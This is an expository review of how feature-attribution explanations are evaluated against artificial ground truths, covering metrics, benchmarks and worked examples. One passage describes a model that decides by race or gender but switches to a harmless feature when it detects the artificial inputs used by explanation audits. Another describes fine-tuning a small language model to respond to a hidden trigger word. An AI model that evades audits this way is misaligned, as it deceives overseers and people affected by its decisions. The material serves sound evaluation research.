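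The list of 40 genes is the right reference for the biologist, but not for judging whether a method describes the regression. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask anyone who reports Shapley values in a paper to name the version they computed.

### Dividing credit for joint use

Even when an evaluator knows the model's full rule, more than one oracle is possible if concepts act jointly. In the six-concept example, an evaluator may credit B with the 2 points lost when it is removed or with its equal share of 1 point.

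This choice also affects oracles that contain less detail than a number for each feature. An oracle can be a set of features that matter, a ranking, or a graded score:

| Form of oracle | Credit by single removal | Credit by equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Set | A, B, C | A, B, C, D, E |
| Ranking | A; B and C; D, E and F | A; B and C; D and E; F |
| Graded score for A to F | 3, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

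Under both conventions, A ranks first and B and C tie for second, but the conventions differ on whether D and E matter at all.

An oracle can also specify signs. In one benchmark reviewed by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, a network classifies whether a circle is larger than a square, so the circle's pixels should count for "yes" and the square's against it. Signs matter for gating, where one concept lowers the output by switching another off. Twelve of the 16 benchmarks use only a set, which can't distinguish a main cause from a minor one. The review also found that the attribution method that scores best differs between benchmarks.

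The choice of convention for the oracle may determine which method scores best. If the oracle is the loss from removing one feature at a time, occlusion with the same baseline scores perfectly because it performs the same subtraction, while Shapley values look wrong about B, C, D and E. If the oracle is the equal share, Shapley values look right and occlusion looks wrong about those features.

Chen and colleagues ranked loan applicants' features by both kinds of Shapley value, then set the top features to their average one after another and measured the predicted risk of default. The predicted risk fell far more with the ranking that ignores correlations. For a linear model, though, the Shapley values behind that ranking are exactly the effect of setting each feature to its average, so it was bound to lower the prediction more.

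The circularity is even more direct in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), which checks its artificial oracle by comparing it with LIME's output. It concludes from the close match that the oracle is correct, but an oracle accepted because it agrees with LIME can't provide an independent test of LIME.

### Deletion tests without an oracle

Many evaluators avoid the choice of an oracle by using a deletion test. They remove features in the order that a method ranks them and watch the score. The faster it falls, the better they judge the method. Redundancy breaks this test, as four possible rankings of the six concepts show:

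| Order of removal | Score left after each removal (from 6) |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 3, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| A, B, C, D, F, E | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| A, B, C, F, D, E | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| A, B, D, E, C, F | 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |

Whichever of D and E is removed first appears useless, because the other keeps the score up. The second and third rankings therefore get identical results, although one of them puts the unused F above D. AND causes the opposite problem, because removing C changes nothing once B is gone. The fourth ranking gets the best result in the table by moving C below D and E, which is wrong under both conventions for dividing credit.

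The outcome also depends on how the evaluator removes features. Ju and colleagues point out that deleting a single word and recording the change is itself an attribution method, known as leave-one-out. They compared it with two other methods, Marg and HEDGE, on a classifier of film reviews. Leave-one-out scored best when the test deleted words. Marg, which replaces words with ones a language model thinks likely, scored best when the test made similar replacements. HEDGE came last in both of these tests but scored best when the test padded out the words ranked unimportant.

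*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general reason. Many tests measure how well an explanation predicts the model's output on altered inputs. For any such test, one can define a method that minimises the error and so gets the best score. With squared error and random noise around the input, that method is a form of LIME, and as the noise shrinks it becomes the gradient.

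In ROAR (remove and retrain), the evaluator deletes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, trains a new model on what is left, and counts a large loss of accuracy in the attribution method's favour. Retraining prevents the model from failing merely because the altered images look strange. But the new model can learn to use E once D is gone, even if the old one never did. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another problem. Features with negative attributions survive the deletion, and these often carry a lot of information about the class.

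Under ROAR, all three gradient-based methods that Cai and colleagues tested did worse than random removal when 90% of features were removed. When they kept the top-ranked features and deleted the rest, integrated gradients consistently ranked first. Keeping features is the fairer test when features are redundant, since D alone is enough to preserve the point that D and E share. But it can't be used to tell whether the original model used D, E or both.

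### The SAIG framework

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' review named artificial oracles SAIG, for "synthetic artificial intelligence ground truth". A later paper, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* by Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), builds such oracles by intervention for three kinds of data. It defines a part's importance as the model's output with the part minus the output without it. Because the oracle describes the model and not the data, a poor model doesn't invalidate it.

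The starting point is FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds whose species depend on parts such as beak, wings and tail. The training images include birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings is not an unusual input for the network. The researchers reduced the birds to black-and-white silhouettes. They also converted each outline to a series of distances from the bird's centre, producing a time series in which a wing appears as a stretch of the curve.

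For tables they used three features with values from 0 to 1 in steps of one hundredth. The label is "yes" when

$$0.5 \sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_1\right) + 0.25 \sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_2\right) + 0.125 \sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

When every feature is 0 or 1, this is equivalent to $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$). Here the intervention lowers one feature by a single step instead of removing it.

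The paper tests nine methods. The table below gives their average similarity to the oracle, where 1 is a perfect match and a dash means the researchers did not run the method on that data.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT (compares each unit's activity with a baseline) | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
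| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP (estimates Shapley values by sampling) | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE (averages over random masks) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP (Shapley values for stretches of time), two versions | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – |
| LORE (fits a decision tree near the input) | – | – | 0.784 |

The gradient's score of 0.980 is probably due mostly to the choice of oracle. The oracle lowers a feature by one hundredth and records the change, which is very nearly a measurement of the gradient. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP used a baseline of zero, so they measured what a feature contributes compared with having none of it. Their lower scores may largely reflect this difference in what was measured.

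The silhouette scores vary too much to rank the methods. For integrated gradients, the standard deviation across images was 0.430, larger than the average. A second measure, of whether a method separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, reversed the order. LIME scored 0.932 on it and the gradient scored 0.500, the level of chance. LIME benefited because it works with patches that separate the bird from the background.

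KernelSHAP failed almost completely on time series, perhaps because it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no single method can be best for all tasks. They may be right, but the oracle also changed between tasks, from removing a whole part to lowering a number by one step.

### An objection from the AXE researchers

Some researchers prefer to evaluate explanations without an oracle. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing explanations with an ideal one hides differences between models. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well but may work differently inside. If the ideal explanation depends only on the input, as when evaluators expect every image network to highlight the dog, a method scores highest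 by giving the same explanation for every model in the set.

Their worked example has two linear models with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.3). Common scores measure only whether an explanation puts the features in the right order with the right signs. An explanation that gives both features positive values, with the larger value for the first, therefore scores perfectly on both models, even though the features' relative importance differs between them.

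An alternative, AXE, tests whether the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. It finds the real cases most similar to the input on those features alone, then uses the model's outputs for those cases to predict its output for the input. The explanation scores well if the prediction is right. AXE never runs the model on artificial inputs.

This protects AXE against a known trick, in which a model decides real cases by race or gender but switches to a harmless feature whenever it receives the kind of artificial input that LIME or SHAP generates. In ten tests with such models, AXE always scored the true explanation above the false ones. Of two measures based on altering the input, one failed in three of the tests and the other in seven.

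A defender of oracles can concede that an oracle fixed by the image, whatever the network, rewards the wrong thing. But an oracle can also be defined for one model and one input, as it is with intervention. In the linear example, the two models have different oracles, and the difference doesn't show in the scores because they discard the sizes. A score that compared the sizes would detect it.

AXE also measures importance in the data. If a model uses only $x$, and $y$ is always a copy of $x$, an explanation that attributes the output to $y$ alone gets the same AXE score as one that attributes it to $x$. Under XOR with evenly mixed inputs, either feature alone predicts the output no better than an unused feature does, so AXE detects their importance only if it tests them together. AXE is still a useful check where no oracle exists, but Rawal and colleagues could count its ten successes only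 because they had an oracle in their knowledge of which feature the models used.

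## How is agreement with the oracle measured?

For each input, the oracle assigns a number $o_i$ to each feature $i$, and the attribution method assigns a number $a_i$. An evaluator has to reduce these two lists of numbers to a single score, and every common way of doing so loses some information.

Most evaluators compare the order of the features instead of the raw numbers. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 thought that the values from different methods were not directly comparable. For instance, a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. Twenty-one considered which features ranked highest to be the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten.

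### Correlation and overlap

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two lists follow a straight line when plotted against each other:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(o_i - \bar o)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (o_i - \bar o)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over the features. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and does not depend on the scale of the attributions, so doubling all of them leaves it unchanged. Adding 1 to every attribution also leaves it unchanged, even though this gives credit to unused features.

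Spearman's rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Tied features share the average of the places they occupy, so two features tied for second place both get rank 2.5. Without ties, the formula simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks and $n$ is the number of features. Rho is blind to spacing as well as scale. Scores of 3, 2.9 and 0 count the same as scores of 3, 0.1 and 0.

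Kendall's tau compares the features two at a time. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same feature first, and discordant if they put different ones first. The version that SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, calculates by default is tau-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)}}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, $T$ is the number of pairs tied only in the first list, and $U$ is the number tied only in the second. Without ties, tau is the share of concordant pairs minus the share of discordant pairs. Like rho, it does not depend on the spacing between values.

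Top-k overlap uses only the sets $O_k$ and $A_k$, the $k$ most important features according to the oracle and the method:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|O_k \cap A_k|}{k}, \qquad \text{Jaccard similarity} = \frac{|O_k \cap A_k|}{|O_k \cup A_k|}$$

If the overlap is $s$, the Jaccard similarity is $s/(2 - s)$, so 8 shared features out of 10 give an overlap of 0.8 and a Jaccard similarity of 0.67. Neither measure depends on the order within the top $k$ or on the features ranked below it. Krishna and colleagues also define stricter versions. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both.

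### Scoring the six-concept example

For the input with all six concepts present, the oracle gives A to F the scores (3, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) if it divides credit for joint effects equally. Occlusion gives (3, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0), which misses D and E. The last column of the table shows the results for an invented explanation that detects all five concepts in use but swaps the scores of A and B.

| Measure | Occlusion: (3, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0) | A and B swapped: (1, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
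|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Top-3 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Top-5 overlap | 0.8 or 1 | 1 |

Occlusion gets high scores although it treats two of the five concepts as unused. All three correlations are also higher for occlusion than for the explanation that found all five. Pearson correlation depends heavily on A, which has by far the largest oracle score. Spearman's rho hardly falls because D and E are already near the bottom of the oracle's ranking, so tying them with F changes their ranks by only half a place.

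The top-5 overlap has two values because occlusion gives D, E and F the same score of 0, and only two of them fit into the top five. Software that breaks ties by column order picks D and E, for a perfect score. If F's column came first, the overlap would be 4/5, even though the attributions would be the same.

Sign agreement detects the failure if zero counts as its own sign, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). The oracle gives D and E positive values and occlusion gives them zero, so the sign agreement for the top five is 3/5 however ties are broken.

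### Choosing k

The top-3 overlap could not have revealed the problem, because D and E are in fourth and fifth place. But a larger $k$ raises the lowest possible overlap. With six features and $k = 5$, each list leaves out only one feature, so the overlap is always at least 4/5.

A random ranking scores $k/n$ on average, since each of the oracle's top $k$ features has a $k/n$ chance of being among $k$ features picked at random. Here that is 5/6, or 0.83, so an overlap of 0.8 is worse than chance. Krishna and colleagues used $k = 5$ for their data on criminal defendants, which has only seven features. They found somewhat higher values for top-k overlap than for rank agreement, but random rankings would show the same pattern, averaging 0.71 for overlap and 0.14 for rank agreement.

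Ideally, $k$ is the number of features that the model uses for the given input. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested attribution methods on networks trained on artificial tables with 20 features. In one task, six features helped to determine the label, so $k$ was 6. But the task had three classes, and the score for each class depended on only three or four of those six features. If the oracle for an input describes the score of a single class, as it does in another of Katakam's tasks, then two or three of its top six features have a true score of zero. The choice among zero-score features is arbitrary, which may partly explain why the best method reached an overlap of only 0.52 on this task.

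In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) proposed choosing $k$ separately for each input and each method. They select every word whose attribution is higher than both its neighbours' and above the sentence's average. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, this selected an average of 4.5 words for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. People who marked the important words chose about four.

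The proposal raised the agreement of integrated gradients and gradient times input with the other methods. For gradient times input, the gain was 0.10 over a fixed $k$ of 1 but only 0.01 over a $k$ of 5, and there was no gain over larger values. These figures measure agreement between methods, so they don't show that the selected words were right. The rule is also a poor fit for concepts that work together, because two neighbouring words can never both be peaks. If a classifier needs both "not" and "bad" and they are adjacent, the selection will leave out at least one. The order of columns in a table is arbitrary, so peaks are also meaningless for tabular data.

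A simpler precaution is to report the overlap at several values of $k$. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared attributions across networks that differed only in the randomness of their training, and reported the overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. Setting $k$ as a percentage keeps the chance level roughly the same for every dataset, but it doesn't guarantee that any of the values matches the number of features the model uses.

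### SHAP and LIME in a credit-risk audit

Overlap and rank correlation can give very different impressions of the same two rankings. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model to predict loan defaults from 17 input columns and ranked the columns by overall importance with SHAP and LIME. The two top-10 lists shared 8 features, but on those 8, Kendall's tau was only 0.43 and Spearman's rho 0.52. Without ties, a tau of 0.43 means that the methods agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs. With so few features, neither correlation was statistically significant.

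Much of the 0.8 overlap could also arise by chance. Two random rankings of 17 features would share about 5.9 of their top 10 on average, and 8 or more about 5% of the time. SHAP and LIME shared only one of their top three features. LIME's top-ranked feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh for SHAP. The correlations leave out that disagreement because they cover only the features in both top 10s.

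This audit compared two methods with each other, not with an oracle, so we can't tell from it which ranking was closer to the truth. Pratama and Tseng also computed SHAP for 100 applicants and LIME for 50, which may explain some of the difference. Their system averaged the two methods' scores and passed on the top four features. That was sensible, but when methods agree on the set of top features and not on their order, combining the sets is easier to defend.

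### Ties among unused features

In many benchmarks, the model uses only a few features and the oracle assigns exactly zero to the rest. Attribution methods rarely assign exactly zero, because a trained network usually responds at least slightly to every input. Correlation measures then penalise a method for ranking the unused features, although no ranking of them would be correct.

Katakam's simplest task, in which the class scores are weighted sums, has five useful features and fifteen useless ones. A method that ranks the five perfectly but gives the other fifteen tiny, unequal scores gets a Spearman's rho of only 0.76 and a tau-b of 0.67. The best method in the experiment averaged a rho of 0.71, which is modest compared with 1 but close to 0.76. Leaving the useless features out of the comparison would remove the problem, but a method could then give them large scores without being penalized.

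### Signed or absolute scores

A concept that lowers the output by 2 comes last in a ranking by signed score but may come first in a ranking by absolute value. Krishna and colleagues note that the top $k$ features are typically chosen by absolute value. Katakam also takes absolute values, then divides them by their sum before scoring. When signs are ignored, a method that gets every sign wrong can still match the oracle perfectly. This matters most for gating, where the sign shows which concept switches the other off.

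Signs also matter when an evaluator averages attributions over many inputs. In the credit model, the attribution for income had its more common sign for only 53% of the applicants examined, so positive and negative values would largely cancel in a signed average. Averaging absolute values avoids this but hides that the direction varies.

### Averaging over inputs

Benchmarks often compute the agreement for each input and then average the results. For occlusion in the six-concept example, the mean Spearman's rho is 0.95. But that mean covers only 52 of the 64 possible inputs, because a correlation is undefined when all the numbers in either list are equal. For six of the excluded inputs, both lists contain only zeros. For the other six, occlusion fails completely, giving every feature zero even though D and E together supply the whole score.

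The alternative is to average the attributions first and then compare the two averaged lists:

| Average over all 64 inputs | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle (equal shares) | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Spearman's rho is now only 0.52, because occlusion ranks B and C above D and E, while the oracle ranks them below. A benchmark could correctly report either 0.95 or 0.52 for the same method on the same model. Neither figure measures how well the method tracks a given feature from input to input, which requires a separate correlation for each feature.

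Evaluators must also decide which inputs to include. Katakam scored only those that the network classified correctly, which made up 84% to 92% of the test set, depending on the task. This reduces the blame problem but doesn't remove it, since a network can reach the right answer for the wrong reason. The results also don't cover mistakes, which are often the predictions people most want explained.

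### Other scores used in experiments

When the oracle is only a set of used features, many experiments use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen used feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Occlusion gets 0.8 on the full six-concept input because A, B and C score higher than F, while D and E tie with it.

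Another score is the share of attribution mass on the true features, which is the sum of their absolute attributions divided by the sum for all features. Occlusion scores a perfect 1 here because it attributes nothing to F. This score penalises false alarms but not omissions. In Katakam's weighted-sum task, the winning method depended on the measure. LIME had the best top-k overlap, 0.915 against 0.895 for the paper's own gradient-based method, AGOP-IxG, but it put 17% of its attribution mass on useless features, compared with 7% for AGOP-IxG.

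Mean squared error, the average of $(a_i - o_i)^2$, is the only one of these measures that requires the method's scores to match the oracle's in size. It is appropriate when the method and the oracle use the same units and the same definition of absence. For occlusion, the error is 0.42, and four fifths of that comes from the double credit for B and C. The failure to detect D and E contributes only one fifth because their oracle scores are small.

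### Faithfulness correlation

A similar name belongs to a measure that needs no oracle. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, defined the faithfulness of an explanation as a correlation between attributions and changes in the model's output:

$$\underset{S:\,|S| = m}{\text{corr}} \left( \sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x \text{ with } S \text{ set to baseline}) \right)$$

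The evaluator picks a group size $m$, draws random groups $S$ of $m$ features, and sets the features in each group to their baseline values. For each group, the sum of the attributions should be proportional to the drop in the output. A high faithfulness correlation means that the attributions predict the effects of such removals, but they may still differ from the reference importance of each feature.

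In the six-concept example, the group size decides which explanation wins. These are the exact values over all groups, again for the input with every concept present:

| Features removed together | Occlusion | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

With groups of one, occlusion always scores perfectly, as it does against an oracle based on single removals. Larger groups more often remove D and E together, which reveals their joint effect, or B and C together, which reveals that occlusion counts their joint effect twice. The group size therefore determines the result, and a report of a faithfulness correlation is incomplete without it.

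### Why such criteria disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analysed eight faithfulness criteria, including faithfulness correlation, and found that all eight compare the model's output on the original input with its output on altered inputs. The criteria differ in which claim they derive from the explanation, which altered inputs they use to test it, and how they combine the results.

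To prove that the disagreement can be complete, they use a model with four yes-or-no features. The output is 20 when all four are present, and removing a single feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They score three explanations by three criteria. Infidelity here is the mean squared difference between each feature's attribution and the drop in output when that feature is removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only the explanation's top two features remain, and comprehensiveness is the drop when those two are removed.

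| Attributions | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The three criteria give different winners because the features interact. The first feature matters most when the others are present, but the first and second are worth only 1 without the rest. All three criteria are calculated correctly, and more data wouldn't make them agree.

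Shanklin and colleagues argue that evaluators should justify a criterion by what the explanation is for. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give credit history and credit use 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. Correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

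Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this notice, but when two factors are joined by OR, it would name neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice supports comparing applicants with someone close to the approval threshold, but doesn't settle how to rank factors that act jointly.

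## How do the methods score on models whose rules were built by hand?

XAI-Units, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, pairs small hand-built networks with synthetic data that exercise one rule each.

In the weighted-sum network, each of ten numbers has a fixed weight. The conflict network adds ten yes-or-no features, each of which cancels one of the numbers. In the interaction network, a yes-or-no feature changes a number's weight instead of cancelling it. Two more networks compute AND and OR over ten features. The team ran methods from Captum, an open-source attribution library, on 1,000 test inputs per network and repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the mean squared error against a numerical oracle, so 0 is perfect.

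| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME (plain linear fit) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

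Every method recovers the weighted sum. The other columns depend heavily on how Lee and colleagues defined the oracle.

### AND and OR over ten features

The AND and OR networks use +1 for true and −1 for false, in both the features and the output. The oracle compares each input with a reference that has the opposite output. The reference's features are all false if the input's output is true, and all true if it is false. The two outputs differ by 2, which the oracle divides equally among the features that differ. For an OR with five true features, each true feature gets 0.4 and the false ones get 0.

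Integrated gradients must return the same equal shares if it starts from the same reference, so its score of 0.000 confirms only that the software works.

An all-zero explanation provides a baseline for judging the other errors. If the ten features are coin flips, its error is about 0.092. Gradient times input is no better, with an error of 0.094 on AND. A ten-feature AND is nearly always false and stays false under a small change, so the gradient is nearly always zero. LIME is only modestly better than the all-zero explanation. When an OR has five true features, an unweighted linear fit gives each of them 0.125 instead of 0.4, because a feature makes a difference only when the other four are switched off. KernelSHAP is much worse than the all-zero explanation.

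Gradient times input has an error of 3.287 on OR, almost exactly what a slope of 2 at every feature, true or false, would produce. This error must come from how that particular network is wired rather than from OR itself, because gradient times input would again score about 0.094 on an OR network built by negating the inputs and output of the AND network. The other methods have nearly the same error on OR as on AND.

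### The order of removal

For a number $x$ and the feature $c$ that cancels it, the oracle in the conflict network is

$$o_c = f(x, c) - f(x, 0), \qquad o_x = f(x, 0) - f(0, 0).$$

These formulas remove $c$ first and $x$ second. Suppose that $x$ would add $u$ to the output if nothing cancelled it. When $c$ is active, the possible attributions are:

| | $x$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle ($c$ removed first) | $u$ | $-u$ |
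| Opposite order ($x$ removed first) | 0 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | $u/2$ | $-u/2$ |
| The three gradient-based methods on this network | 0 | 0 |

The gradient-based methods return zeros because the network cancels $x$ by pushing a unit's input below zero, where its output is flat. On the product formula for gating, $x - xy$, integrated gradients would give the same halves as Shapley values. Those halves are half as far from the oracle's values as the zeros are, so their squared error is a quarter of 0.175, or 0.044, which is close to the 0.055 that Shapley sampling scored.

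In the interaction network, the oracle removes the number first and the yes-or-no feature second. It therefore credits the number with its full effect at its current weight and gives no credit to the yes-or-no feature, which sets that weight. The gradient-based methods return the same attributions and score 0.000. Shapley sampling gives the yes-or-no feature half of the change in weight and scores 0.073.

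If Lee and colleagues had removed $x$ first in the conflict network too, integrated gradients would have scored 0.000 there as well. The error of exact Shapley values would have stayed the same, since they lie halfway between the values that the two orders give. Shapley sampling's lead on conflicts and its deficit on interactions therefore both result from the order of removal.

Another network in the benchmark tests whether methods credit a feature whose value of 0 is informative, like a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues write that a method should ideally give such a feature a non-zero score. But their oracle formula replaces the feature with 0, which is already its value, so the feature's reference importance is 0.

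### Two estimates of the same quantity

KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling both estimate Shapley values, but on AND, KernelSHAP's error is 0.355 and Shapley sampling's is 0.010, probably because KernelSHAP runs the model fewer times. By default, Captum fits KernelSHAP's linear model to 50 samples. According to Captum's *Shapley Value Sampling* page, Shapley sampling uses 25 random feature orders by default, which takes about 250 runs with ten features. Lee and colleagues don't state their settings, but the results are consistent with the defaults. Each order gives the whole 2 points to a single feature, so with 25 orders, random variation alone produces an average error of about 0.012.

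KernelSHAP is exact on the weighted sum because 50 samples are enough to recover ten slopes when the function is linear. Interactions add scatter around the fitted line, and with few samples that scatter distorts the estimated slopes. KernelSHAP's error is largest on the conflict network, which has 20 features to estimate. For ten yes-or-no features, 1,024 runs would have given the exact Shapley values, so the KernelSHAP row mainly shows the effect of small samples.

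Hand-built models can also expose faults in software. In one network, some features add the same amount to every class score and so can't affect the class probabilities. DeepLIFT gave these features large attributions, with an error of 62.9. Because the model was known to be right, Lee and colleagues checked the code and found that Captum applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Moving the step reduced the error to 0.000.

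### The same rules after training

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks, with three hidden layers of 100 units, on the same data.

| Method | Conflict | Interaction | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.034 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.061 | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| Gradient times input | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.068 | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.034 |
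| KernelSHAP | 0.574 | 0.131 | 0.187 | 0.180 |
| LIME (plain linear fit) | 0.253 | 0.104 | 0.072 | 0.063 |

On AND and OR, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley sampling now have almost the same error. Because the methods are so different, the shared error probably comes from the networks. The trained AND networks had a mean squared prediction error of only 0.001, but this is weak evidence that they had learned the rule. With coin-flip inputs, all ten features are true in only one of 1,024 cases, so a network that always answered "false" would have an error of just 0.004. The correct attributions for such a network would all be zero. The prediction errors varied between runs by about 0.003, so one or more of the five networks may have learned little more than to answer "false".

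### A trigger word in a language model

For text, Lee and colleagues trained a rule into an existing model instead of setting weights. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". A second version, trained more aggressively, followed the rule reliably but got worse at other tasks. It solved 8% of a set of school maths problems, while the original model solved about half.

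The oracle is the trigger word. The score is its attribution divided by the sum of all positive attributions, so a score of 1 means that the trigger word received all the positive attribution.

| Method | Milder version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation (occlusion of one word at a time) | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
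| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Ablation suits this rule perfectly because the trigger is necessary and sufficient, so only removing the trigger changes the answer. If the prompt had contained two copies of the trigger, ablation would have given neither of them credit, because removing one would have left the other to produce the same answer.

Integrated gradients did worst. Lee and colleagues note that its straight path from a blank to a word passes through points that correspond to no word. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may have little to do with the rule.

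Both versions gave the trained response reliably, so the low scores in the milder version don't mean that the rule was absent. In that version, removing any of the prompt's many other words probably also made the response slightly less likely. Their small positive attributions can then add up to more than the trigger's.

### Chemical groups as a rule

Long before these networks were built, researchers could easily make labels with a known cause from chemical data. A program can check whether a molecule contains a given group of atoms, so researchers can invent a rule and use it to label any number of real molecules. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2018) used 16 such rules built from ten chemical groups, for example "naphthalene and no primary amine". A molecule that satisfied the rule counted as binding to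 an imaginary protein. The researchers collected 1,200 molecules for each combination of groups present and absent, so that no combination was over-represented.

The researchers trained two kinds of graph network on each rule and computed integrated gradients for every atom. Their score, attribution AUC, is the AUROC over the atoms of one molecule, averaged over all test molecules. Atoms in a required group should rank high. Atoms in a forbidden group should count against binding, so the researchers reversed the signs of their attributions before computing the AUROC. When a rule had both kinds of group, they averaged the two results.

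An OR rule has several correct answers, because a network can satisfy "phenyl or alkyne" by detecting either group or both. *Using Attribution to Decode Binding Mechanism in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (McCloskey, Taly and colleagues, 2019), the later journal version, therefore scores each explanation against every correct answer and keeps the best result. In the six-concept example, this would accept D alone, E alone or both. The paper treats repeated copies of a group in the same way.

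| Rule | Accuracy of the two networks (AUC) | Attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 and 1.0 | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| Ether or no alkyne | 0.992 and 1.0 | 0.91 and 0.90 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.77 and 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 and 0.99 | 0.70 and 0.60 |

The networks were almost perfect on test molecules, but attribution AUC was lower for rules that required more groups. To find out whether the attribution method or the networks caused the low scores, the researchers altered molecules at atoms with unexpected attributions. For one molecule with an amine, an ether and a phenyl ring, a small change that kept all three groups lowered the predicted binding probability from 0.97 to 0.20. The researchers found at least one such failure for every rule with a low attribution AUC, and concluded that the networks had not learned the rules.

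That was a good investigation, and it proved that the networks were flawed. It did not establish how much of the missing score was due to them, because McCloskey and colleagues assumed that integrated gradients was faithful.

In 2020, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues reused the rule that required an amine, an ether and a benzene ring. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* compared methods on this rule and on simpler tasks. Integrated gradients and class activation maps (CAM) were the most accurate. CAM weights each atom's final-layer activity by the network's output weights. But attribution accuracy declined late in training, even without overfitting.

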